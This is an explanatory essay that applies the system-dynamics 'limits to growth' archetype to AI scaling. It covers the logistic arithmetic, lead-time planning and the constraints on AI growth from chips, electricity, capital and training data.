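# The limits to growth archetype and constraints on AI scaling

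## The limits to growth archetype: how it works and what it advises

The limits to growth archetype comes from system dynamics, the study of how feedback loops, or circles of cause and effect, make a system change over time. An archetype in this field is a small, recurring arrangement of feedback loops with a typical behaviour and a standard piece of advice. In this one, growth feeds further growth, then runs into a constraint that slows it down. Managers often know the pattern as "limits to success". Consultants have used it to explain failed airlines and stalled diets, and researchers have since applied it to AI.

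### Two loops

A reinforcing loop is a circle of causes in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows (2009) gives the example of industrial capital. Factories make goods, and firms invest part of the proceeds in more factories, which make more goods. The result is exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling over a fixed period. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of this doubling time, so money at 7 per cent interest doubles in about ten years. Reinforcing loops can also drive decline. Eroded soil supports fewer plants, and with fewer roots to hold it, the soil erodes faster.

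In a balancing loop, a change sets off effects that counteract it. Hot coffee cools quickly at first and then more slowly, because the rate of cooling depends on how much hotter the coffee is than the room.

In the limits to growth archetype, a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop act on the same quantity. While the quantity is small, the reinforcing loop dominates and the balancing loop has little visible effect on the data. Meadows argues that the balancing loop must still be there, since no physical system can grow forever in a finite environment. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell us when the limit will start to slow growth, which is usually what people disagree about.

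In *Systems Archetypes III*, Kim (2000) illustrates the pattern with a computer maker. Marketing raises sales, which pay for more marketing. But even when sales are flat, the number of customers who may call for technical support keeps rising, so calls can outgrow the support desk's capacity while sales still look steady. Service then gets worse and sales growth slows. The company responds with more marketing, which now wins fewer customers per dollar. Depending on the business, some customers come back once the support desk has caught up, and others never do.

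### The archetype and the book

The archetype is easily confused with *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a famous book that Donella Meadows wrote with Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The book is based on a computer model of the world economy, adapted from one that Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, had published the year before. The archetype got its name later, from *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) by the management writer Peter Senge. According to *Limits to Success*, an article in the management newsletter The Systems Thinker, Senge coined the term "archetype" in that book, but the idea is older. *Mad, Bad and Dangerous To Know?* (Lane and Smart, 1994) traces the form of about half of Senge's archetypes to diagrams that Donella Meadows drew in 1982.

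The world model produces figures that anyone can compare with history, whereas the archetype is a sketch with two loops and no dates. The book's forecasts therefore can't refute the archetype if they are wrong, or show that it fits some other case if they are right.

### The arithmetic

The simplest formula that joins the two loops is the logistic equation:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

C is the quantity that grows, and dC/dt is how fast it grows. The rate r is the growth rate C would have with no constraint. K is the carrying capacity, the highest level of C that the limiting factor can sustain. The limiting factor is the one input that holds growth back at a given time. The term rC represents the reinforcing loop, since more C brings more growth. The bracket represents the balancing loop. It is close to 1 while C is small and shrinks toward zero as C approaches K.

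When C = 90 and K = 100, the bracket (1 − C/K) equals 0.10, so C grows at 0.10r, a tenth of its unconstrained rate. Doubling r raises the growth rate to 0.20r and leaves the ceiling at 100. Doubling K raises the growth rate to 0.55r, since 1 − 90/200 = 0.55, and raises the ceiling to 200. At C = 10, however, doubling r raises the growth rate from 0.90r to 1.80r, while doubling K raises it only to 0.95r. Pushing growth harder is therefore the better policy early on, which probably helps to explain why people keep doing it for too long.

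Raising the ceiling delays the slowdown less than one might expect. If C starts at 1, its growth in absolute terms peaks when C reaches K/2, at about 4.6/r for K = 100 and 5.3/r for K = 200. The difference of 0.7/r is one unconstrained doubling time, and each further doubling of K adds about one more. Meadows gets the same result from a different model, in which an oil company drains a nonrenewable field. The field holds 200 years' supply at the initial rate of extraction. With capital growing at 5 per cent a year, extraction peaks after about 40 years, and a field twice as large delays the peak by only about 14 years, the doubling time at 5 per cent.

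The timing of a rise in the ceiling also matters. If K doubles at the outset, C reaches 180 at about 7.5/r. If K doubles only when C reaches 90, C reaches 180 at about 9.2/r, roughly two and a half doubling times later, because growth slows as C approaches the old ceiling.

The ceiling K can also grow. If it grows at a steady rate g that is lower than r, C eventually grows at g too and settles at a fraction 1 − g/r of K. For example, if C would double every year without a ceiling, and the ceiling doubles every three years, C ends up doubling every three years and stays at two thirds of the ceiling. Growth has then slowed but not stopped, though the difference may not be visible on a chart covering only a year or two.

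### Finding the limit in time

The archetype's advice follows from the case of C = 90. When growth slows, The Systems Thinker's article recommends finding and removing the limiting factor "while you still have time and money to do so", rather than redoubling whatever produced the growth, as people tend to do. Its main example is People Express, a low-fare American airline that grew by adding aircraft and routes. More capacity brought more passengers, whose fares paid for more capacity. But the airline ran short of trained staff, service got worse, passengers left, and it went under. According to the article, hiring faster would not have saved it, because good service took years of steady training. Competitors had also begun to match the airline's fares on some routes, so the staff shortage may not have been the only cause.

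Daniel Kim turned the advice into a planning routine in an article that first appeared in 1993. Kim (2012), in *Using "Limits to Success" as a Planning Tool*, works through seven steps, mostly with the case of a company that makes laser printers:

1. Identify the growth engines. Kim wants loops here and not single factors: marketing raises sales, and a share of sales goes back into marketing.
2. Work out the doubling time. Printer sales can double in six months.
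3. List the limits that doubled sales would hit, and draw the balancing loops. Kim suggests looking at physical capacity, information systems, staff, management expertise and attitudes, roughly in order from the easiest to spot to the hardest. Buyers of an advanced printer will want technical help.
4. Estimate the change that each limit calls for. The company needs 20 to 30 more support people (Kim's planning table has 25 to 50).
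5. Estimate the lead time, from the decision to working supply. A new assembly line takes six months. Hiring and training the support people takes a year.
6. Balance growth against capacity. If the company cannot hire fast enough, it can tie the marketing budget to the quality of support, so that sales slow by choice and not because customers leave.
7. Ask whether the growth strategy is still worth pursuing.

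The comparison between steps 2 and 5 matters most. Sales double twice in the year that hiring takes, so a company that hires for twice its current sales will have four times those sales when its new people are ready. In general, planners have to build for current demand multiplied by 2 to the power of lead time divided by doubling time, a factor that grows quickly as the lead time gets longer.

Kim argues that the signal for adding capacity should depend on how long the capacity takes to build. A firm that can add support staff quickly can wait for the number of calls to rise. A slower firm has to act on weaker evidence, such as the number of customers or even its own marketing plans. Idle capacity is also expensive, and Kim calls having too much for long periods almost as bad as having too little. The archetype gives a reason to build early, but a planner needs numbers to decide how much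 to build.

### Layers of limits

When a limit is relieved, growth continues until it meets the next one. Meadows starts from the chemist Justus von Liebig's rule for grain, that extra nitrogen does not help a crop that lacks phosphorus. She adds that growth changes which input is scarce. In a model of a young company that Forrester used for teaching at MIT, good salespeople bring in more orders than the factory can fill. Management expands the factory and hires quickly, and quality drops because the workers lack skill. Training restores quality and orders pick up again, but then the company falls behind on paperwork.

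In the formula, K is the lowest of several ceilings. If one input caps C at 100 and another caps it at 120, doubling the first raises K to 120, not 200. Meadows recommends watching for the next limiting factor while relieving the current one. She does not think this makes growth endless, and argues that a company or city must eventually choose which limits to live within or have its surroundings impose them.

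### Two variants

In the growth and underinvestment archetype, capacity arrives too late. Kim describes a firm whose service gets worse as demand outgrows its capacity. The managers are slow to notice and then take time to build, and by then customers have left, so new capacity seems unnecessary. If the managers respond with cuts, service gets even worse and the firm shrinks because of a limit it could have removed. The outcome depends on whether the firm can add capacity before its customers lose patience.

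In overshoot and collapse, growth erodes the limit, so K falls as C rises. Meadows models a fishery in which profits pay for more boats. With ordinary boats, the fleet overshoots slightly, then levels off. With better fish-finding equipment, the fleet and the fish stock swing up and down. With even better equipment, both collapse, because the boats stay profitable until hardly any fish remain.

### How well the evidence supports archetypes

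Archetypes are easy to teach and recognise, perhaps too easy. They belong to a wider concept, "generic structure", which Lane and Smart (1996) reviewed in *Reinterpreting 'generic structure'* and found only superficially unified. In their 1994 conference paper, they explain that some system dynamicists use the term for a simplified model of one kind of situation, such as a growing market, some for a mathematical building block, and others for an archetype, which carries a general lesson from one field to another. These need different kinds of support. People in the relevant trade can check a model of a market, but an archetype is supposed to apply everywhere, and Lane and Smart say that belief in its usefulness depends on accepting the whole way of thinking around it.

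Their sharper objection is that someone who has learnt the archetypes may infer a limit directly from a flattening curve, whereas system dynamicists ordinarily treat behaviour as only a hint about structure. Sales can level off because the market is full, the help desk is overloaded, or a rival has cut its prices, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Limits to growth is less open to this objection than vaguer archetypes, because its loops can be written as an equation and an analyst can try to estimate r and K. But the argument then depends on those estimates, and the archetype has only suggested what to estimate.

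Direct tests are rare. *An empirical study of the impact of Systems Thinking and Simulation* reports a randomised trial that Green, Molloy and Duggan ran with 106 adults in summer 2020. Everyone read an ordinary account of a deer herd that outgrows its food supply. One group also worked through a section on systems thinking, which covered feedback loops and the limits to growth archetype. Another ran simulations of the herd, a third did both, and a control group did neither. All four groups then took a quiz on the deer and another on a collapsing fishery, a problem with the same structure.

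The simulation group averaged 78 per cent on the deer quiz, against 72 for the control group (without one outlying score), a difference unlikely to be chance. The systems-thinking group averaged 76, which was not a statistically significant gain. People who did both scored 73, lower than with either alone. The fishery quiz matters more for archetypes, which are meant to carry lessons from one case to another. On that quiz, the systems-thinking group did no better than the control group, and the simulation group's lead was weak. Yet about three quarters of those who saw the systems-thinking section said it had helped them quite a lot or had transformed how they saw the problem.

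This result should be read cautiously. Archetypes were only one part of a half-hour section in a single unsupervised online session, and Green and colleagues suspect that the combined material overloaded people. The control group had also read the standard remedy, which is to keep growth within the limit. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that learning the pattern is enough to use it elsewhere. The labels also vary. Green and colleagues treat "limits to growth" and "overshoot and collapse" as two names for one archetype, while Kim puts collapse under a separate one, the tragedy of the commons.

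*Using generic system archetypes to support thinking and modelling* (Wolstenholme, 2004) offers a more modest defence of archetypes. Eric Wolstenholme, a consultant who worked on British health care, uses them to guide thinking before and during the building of a model, and to explain its results afterwards. In one example, hospitals answer rising demand by adding capacity. More patients then need care after discharge, but places for that care are short, and the shortage limits the hospitals too. The archetype suggests expanding both together, but it doesn't show how many places are needed. Wolstenholme therefore wants evidence-based quantitative models to support the diagrams wherever possible. That seems about right, and it is the use of the archetype that withstands both the conceptual criticism and the trial.

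### Compute and scaling laws

Applying the archetype to AI requires a few more terms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts the next piece of a text (a token, often a short word or part of a longer one), and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this trillions of times. Running the trained model produces output without changing the parameters.

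As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of running the model rises with use.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's error to its size, its training data and its compute. In the simplest form it is a power law:

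error = a × compute^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs, and b is usually small. If b = 0.05, for example, doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^(−0.05), which cuts it by about 3.4 per cent. Cutting the error by 10 per cent takes 0.9^(−20), or about 8.2, times the compute. Each further 10 per cent cut multiplies the compute by 8.2 again, so each requires a larger absolute increase than the last, and two cuts need about 68 times the starting compute.

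Fitted laws often include a floor below which the error cannot fall, and the rule applies only to the error above that floor. The rule also depends on model size and training data growing along with compute. If the data stay fixed, the gains from increasing the other two shrink, much as adding other nutrients helps Liebig's grain less when one nutrient is scarce.

The power law has diminishing returns but no carrying capacity, K. If compute doubles at regular intervals, the error above the floor falls by the same proportion in each interval. A limit on this kind of progress would have to come from the supply of compute and data.

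## What drives AI scaling, and its limits in chips, energy and capital

### The growth loop

The supply of compute has grown so quickly partly because the revenue it generates helps pay for more compute. In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, You and Bye (2026) describe a loop in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". The links in this loop differ considerably in speed and reliability.

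Scaling laws describe how more compute lowers a model's error by a small and fairly predictable amount. Revenue grows much less regularly as models improve. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic together earned revenue at an annual rate of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. Coding agents, which write software with little supervision, may have passed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, according to You and Bye. ChatGPT's launch produced a similar jump in revenue, but OpenAI's growth then slowed to threefold in 2024.

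Revenue pays for investment, but spending can run well ahead of sales because companies and lenders invest based on the revenue they expect. Turning the money into working compute takes longest because it requires making chips, building data centers and connecting them to power.

The loop could also weaken without a shortage of inputs. If revenue is growing mainly because existing models are reaching new customers, it will level off once most likely customers have them. If each improvement opens up new uses, growth can continue for longer. You and Bye don't settle which is happening. They see a possible slowdown within 2026, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. But the figures are rough, and Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its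 share. If AI revenue keeps tripling each year, it will match the size of today's world economy in about six years, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy.

### A causal map of AI scaling

*Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, January 2025) gives a fuller map, with six reinforcing loops and one balancing loop. In the reinforcing loops, better performance attracts capital, which funds further scaling. Rivals feel pressure to match one another, and hype encourages both speculation and larger models. Bigger models create a reason to build bigger data centres, and vice versa.

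The paper calls its balancing loop the capacity of model scaling and says the scaling laws dictate it. This is the weakest part of the map, since those laws contain no ceiling. The supply limits appear in the paper's text instead, which lists six barriers and treats three of them (performance, data and energy) as limits the industry was already working on. Chip supply is not among the six, a large omission given what happened in 2026.

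Bhardwaj and colleagues also drew no link from social and environmental harm back to growth, because they saw no accountability strong enough to slow that growth. A weak link now exists. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that local concerns have delayed or stopped data centres, including 20 American projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

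Bhardwaj and colleagues read the industry's response to scarce power as a case of "shifting the burden", an archetype in which a quick remedy relieves a symptom while drawing effort away from the underlying cause. New power stations relieve the shortage, but the extra power supplies larger models that need still more, and companies lose interest in "frugal AI" that uses less, which the researchers consider the real solution.

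Whether this is right depends on what the problem is, which can't be determined from the diagram. New supply treats a symptom if the problem is AI's use of resources. But if the problem is that a company can't switch on the chips it has bought, new supply removes the limiting factor, which is the remedy recommended in the limits to growth archetype.

A clearer example of shifting the burden comes from the power industry. American data centre developers who face long waits for a grid connection are planning their own gas-fired plants. The IEA's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. The plants also need gas turbines, which are scarce. Most developers would still prefer to use the grid, so the connection backlog needs fixing.

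### A forecast from 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that by then, training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is roughly 10,000 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

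Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, training drew 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

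On the supply side, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW of capacity by 2030, with about 30 GW available for AI. The largest company might get a third of that and devote 80 per cent of its share to one training run, giving a central estimate of 8 GW. That left a fairly thin margin, and the full range was 2 to 45 GW.

Chip supply seemed less of a constraint. The run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent, and the median projection was that 100 million would be available for training. But the low end of the projection was 20 million, which would leave almost no margin. Epoch AI also considered a "latency wall". Training updates a model in sequence, and each update takes a minimum time because data must pass through the model's layers in order. Processing more text per update helps only up to a point. Epoch AI estimated that this limit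 on run size would be 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or higher, at least 15 times the forecast. The next section covers training data, for which the range of estimates was very wide.

It is too early to judge the forecast for 2030, and Epoch AI has had limited data on the training runs of closed models since early 2025, but the inputs have grown faster than the forecast assumed. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, about as many as the 2030 training run would need. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by then and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If it succeeds, it will have as much capacity in 2027 as the 2024 forecast gave the largest company in 2030. Epoch AI had deliberately limited its power supply estimates to what utilities and independent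 analysts were forecasting. This was reasonable, but it left out most of what companies might do once power became their main problem.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Training runs cannot keep growing fourfold a year indefinitely on a supply that grows 2.5-fold, because they would have to use a rising share of it or run for longer.

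### Lead times and doubling times

Following Kim, the table below compares doubling time with lead time for AI's chips, electricity and capital. The growth rate for chips, 2.5-fold, comes from Epoch AI. The growth rates for electricity and capital, and the lead times for equipment, come from the IEA. The lead time for capital comes from Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which tracks a $50 billion building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025 and for which lenders arranged much of the debt early in 2026.

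| Input | Recent growth in demand | Lead time for new supply | Demand to plan for, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 2.5 times a year (new AI computing capacity) | About 2 years for a new factory | About 6 times today's |
| Transformers | 1.5 times in 2025 (electricity use of AI data centres) | 2 to 3 years | 2.3 to 3.4 times |
| Gas turbines | The same | About 5 years | 7.6 times |
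| Grid connections | The same | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places | 7.6 to 58 times |
| Capital | 1.75 times in 2026 (announced spending by large cloud companies) | A few months | About 1.3 times |

The last column is a rough guide and is probably too high for most rows, because each newer chip does more calculation and so factories don't have to grow as fast as compute. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, for example, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes for Google rose by about 65 per cent in number and doubled in computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

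How much capacity turbine makers should build depends almost entirely on the demand forecast. The IEA expects electricity use by AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 per cent a year. On that forecast, a turbine maker should plan for three times today's demand instead of 7.6 times. A manufacturer that builds for 7.6 times will have idle factories for years if demand only triples. According to the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*, equipment makers are expanding existing plants modestly and building few new ones. That is prudent for each company, but it could lead to the growth and underinvestment pattern.

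### Chips

The shortage of chips has already moved from one component to another, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A step called advanced packaging joins an AI chip's processors to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. In late 2024 and early 2025, four American chip designers were using nearly all the packaging capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips. TSMC expanded, and packaging became easier to get during 2025. Memory then ran short, and Epoch AI expects it to stay short through 2027. Processors may run short next, as newer designs move to TSMC's most advanced production lines.

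This is much like Forrester's young company, where each expansion exposed the next shortage. The 2024 forecast correctly identified packaging and memory as the near-term problems, but it ranked power as the tighter limit, and by 2026 memory was at least as tight. The IEA reports that memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts cited by the agency think current memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, a limit that extra power stations would not raise.

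Processors were easier to get because the four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced production and could outbid makers of phones and computers for more. Outbidding works only while other customers still have capacity to give up.

Some buyers have reportedly started to act on the limiting factor directly by offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a leading memory maker. This shifts part of the risk of overbuilding from the supplier to the customer, and it seems a better answer to underinvestment than waiting for the supplier to become more confident.

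### Energy

The IEA reports that electricity use by AI data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025, compared with 17 per cent for all data centres. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent. Yet the agency's central projection for 2030 hardly changed from the year before, at about 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres, or around 3 per cent of world electricity demand. The agency saw more demand than before, but also tighter bottlenecks that made its faster near-term scenarios less likely.

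Getting electricity to a particular site is much harder than generating it, and generation is unlikely to be the main difficulty at three per cent of world demand. A data centre can't use spare power on the other side of a continent, and Epoch AI found in 2024 that a new transmission line in the United States took about ten years. Batteries, spreading training over several sites, and agreements to cut consumption when the grid is strained could help before new lines are built.

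The IEA also thinks current investment in equipment and chip factories could push demand above its projection after 2030. That fits the lead times in the table, since most turbines ordered in the rush of 2025 will arrive around 2030.

### Capital

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote that capital was "not yet scarce" when the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, could pay for new data centres mostly from their own earnings. That is no longer true. They and some smaller cloud companies announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, which the IEA expected to absorb almost all the cash their operations generate. In June 2026, on its page *AI data centers*, Epoch AI projected that spending at five of these companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

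Hyperscalers are borrowing to fill the gap. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8 per cent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. It also said that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. If so, AI investment is subject to a balancing loop that Bhardwaj and colleagues did not draw, in which more investment makes borrowing more expensive and so discourages further investment.

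Anthropic's financing is the best evidence against a near-term capital limit. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to the company for chips and about $15 billion for data centres, even though its annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced its plans. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding limit in the near term.

Lenders were willing to take some direct risk on an AI company, but suppliers backed most of the money, which complicates this conclusion a little. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, agreed to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75 per cent interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5 per cent, though some of the difference is because its lenders are repaid last. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Broadcom and Google have other businesses, but a slump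 in AI would hurt them at the same time as it triggered their guarantees.

Capital was therefore still available in late 2026, but at a price and with conditions. Unlike turbines, it has almost no lead time, so lenders can supply tens of billions within months and stop just as quickly.

### The compute shortage of 2026

Chips, energy and capital together determine how much compute there is. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the supply of compute about 3.4-fold. If both rates held, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year, and even a tenfold surplus of compute would disappear in a little over two years.

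Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated the supply of tokens by imagining a large open model, Kimi K2.6, running on all of Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute. They calculated how long the chips would take to read a request, which mainly requires calculation, and to write the answer, which mainly requires fast access to memory. They then adjusted the result using 111 real test runs. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens of output a second when requests were short, but only 500 million when each request was the length of a book. Coding agents often need requests this long, so the shortage should affect them first.

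The evidence on demand is much weaker. The tenfold figure comes from the number of tokens that Google and the wider industry process. Providers served all of these tokens, so supply must have kept up, probably through spare capacity, more efficient software and smaller models. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that they don't know which models produced the tokens, and that falling prices encouraged some of the use. They also estimated that if every software engineer who used AI daily did so as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For long requests, providers could comfortably serve the low end of that range but not the high end.

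Supply for agents has since grown faster than projected. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. If demand is really growing tenfold, this narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Prices are better evidence of a shortage than token counts. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, after years of falling computing prices. Anthropic lowered customers' usage limits at busy times. Emberson and Sevilla expected the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones that improve quickly enough to make up for it.

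### How the leading labs outgrow the world's supply

You estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. Including the AI labs of Google and Meta, the share was probably still below half. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, running open models, and work for other cloud customers.

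This left the leading labs room to grow faster than supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. By November, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both faster than the 2.5-fold growth in new capacity. Spending and capacity are not quite comparable because the price of compute changes, but the labs' share was very probably still rising.

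The labs' share of the world's compute can't rise above 100 per cent. In You's example, two labs start with a combined 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. Once it reaches 100 per cent, their compute can grow only as fast as the total, as in the growing-ceiling case in the previous section. Their growth would probably slow earlier, because other users will pay to keep some compute for themselves.

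You therefore expects that within a few years the leading labs will slow down, dominate the industry, or both. He doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies would still add chips every year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could still train new models with the compute they had.

Some evidence suggests that shortages lead to new supply. Packaging became much easier to get within about a year, memory buyers are offering to build the next factories themselves, and the backers of Anthropic's chip loan want to finance more than 20 GW of similar projects by 2028. These are good reasons to doubt any forecast that treats today's bottleneck as permanent. But such responses were already under way when Epoch AI measured growth of 2.5-fold a year, so they don't yet show that supply can keep up with labs growing three- or fourfold.

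The faster rate is especially hard to sustain because of its cost. You notes that AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, and that capital spending might reach $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1 per cent of world output. If chips keep improving at that rate, fourfold annual growth in new capacity would require spending to triple every year, to more than $9 trillion in 2029. Even 2.5-fold growth would require nearly $4 trillion that year. You thinks growth at the labs' recent pace would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

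## The shortage of training data, and synthetic data as a response

A shortage of text can slow scaling because larger training runs need more of it. The usual rule of thumb, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out in 2022, is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter for each token, a run on D tokens uses 6 × (D/20) × D FLOP, or 0.3D². The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute requires twice the text. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens.

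People don't write fast enough to keep up with the growth in training compute. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), web text grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially.

### Forecasts of when the text runs out

Pablo Villalobos and others at Epoch AI have twice estimated when a single training run would use the whole supply. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, with central estimates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The paper put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20 per cent.

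In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the central estimate to 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. They began with the roughly 510 trillion tokens on the part of the web that search engines index. They judged 10 to 40 per cent of the deduplicated text good enough to train on, then scaled the figure up because a model can usefully train on the same text several times. This gave about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest datasets at the time held 10 to 15 trillion.

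The 2022 forecast was based on a supply of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The estimated supply has therefore grown thirtyfold, but the date moved by only four years. This follows the archetype's arithmetic, since at the 2.4-fold annual growth in datasets that Villalobos and colleagues measured, a supply 30 times larger lasts only 3.9 years longer. They estimated that private posts and messages would add only another year and a half, even if the law and users allowed their use.

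The larger estimate came from better training methods rather than newly found text. Researchers had learnt that carefully filtered web pages can beat hand-picked sources, and that repeating text during training does less harm than they had feared. The carrying capacity for text therefore depends partly on training methods, which is a good reason to treat any run-out date as tentative. The date also depends on developers' choices. Many train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. The supply lasts until 2027 if they exceed the rule fivefold, but would have run out in 2025 if they exceeded it a hundredfold.

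Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected that the traditional sources of text would run out soon but that this would not stop compute from growing. Outsiders can't easily check how close the labs are to running out, because the developers of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not disclose the size of their datasets.

### What repetition can add

The easiest response is to train on the same text again. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured how well this works by training models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for one to 16 passes through the data. They compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and with a run of equal compute on fresh text.

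Training on a token a second time was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as training on a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. If the first pass counts in full and each repeat counts as half, five passes over a text are equivalent to three times as much new text, and ten passes to five and a half times as much. Datasets are growing 2.4-fold a year, so a threefold gain covers about 15 months of growth.

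After that, extra compute can make a model worse. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves reached their lowest error at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, and any further compute within the range they tested raised the error. Doubling the unique text nearly doubled the best model size but hardly changed the best number of passes.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a similar ceiling at 200 million tokens. Repetition helped a 300-million-parameter model at first, then made it memorise its training text and do worse on new text. Increasing the parameter count tenfold lowered the error by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends putting compute into larger models once repetition stops helping, but the 200-million-token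 experiments suggest that the gains from larger models also run out fairly soon.

All these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the general pattern probably carries over to larger models, though the exact numbers may not. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could deliver gains equal to those from about 100 times more compute before levelling off.

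### The argument over a wall

The question became public in November 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text, had levelled off. He later said that the world had reached "peak data", and Elon Musk claimed soon afterwards that AI had exhausted all human training data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to the reports with "there is no wall". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* argued that AI's relationship with data was becoming more dynamic and private. OpenMined builds tools for using private data, so it has an interest in that answer.

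The two camps were partly addressing different questions, since Sutskever's claim was about one stage of training and Altman's was about progress as a whole. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and adjusts the model to make them more likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up at about the time these models appeared.

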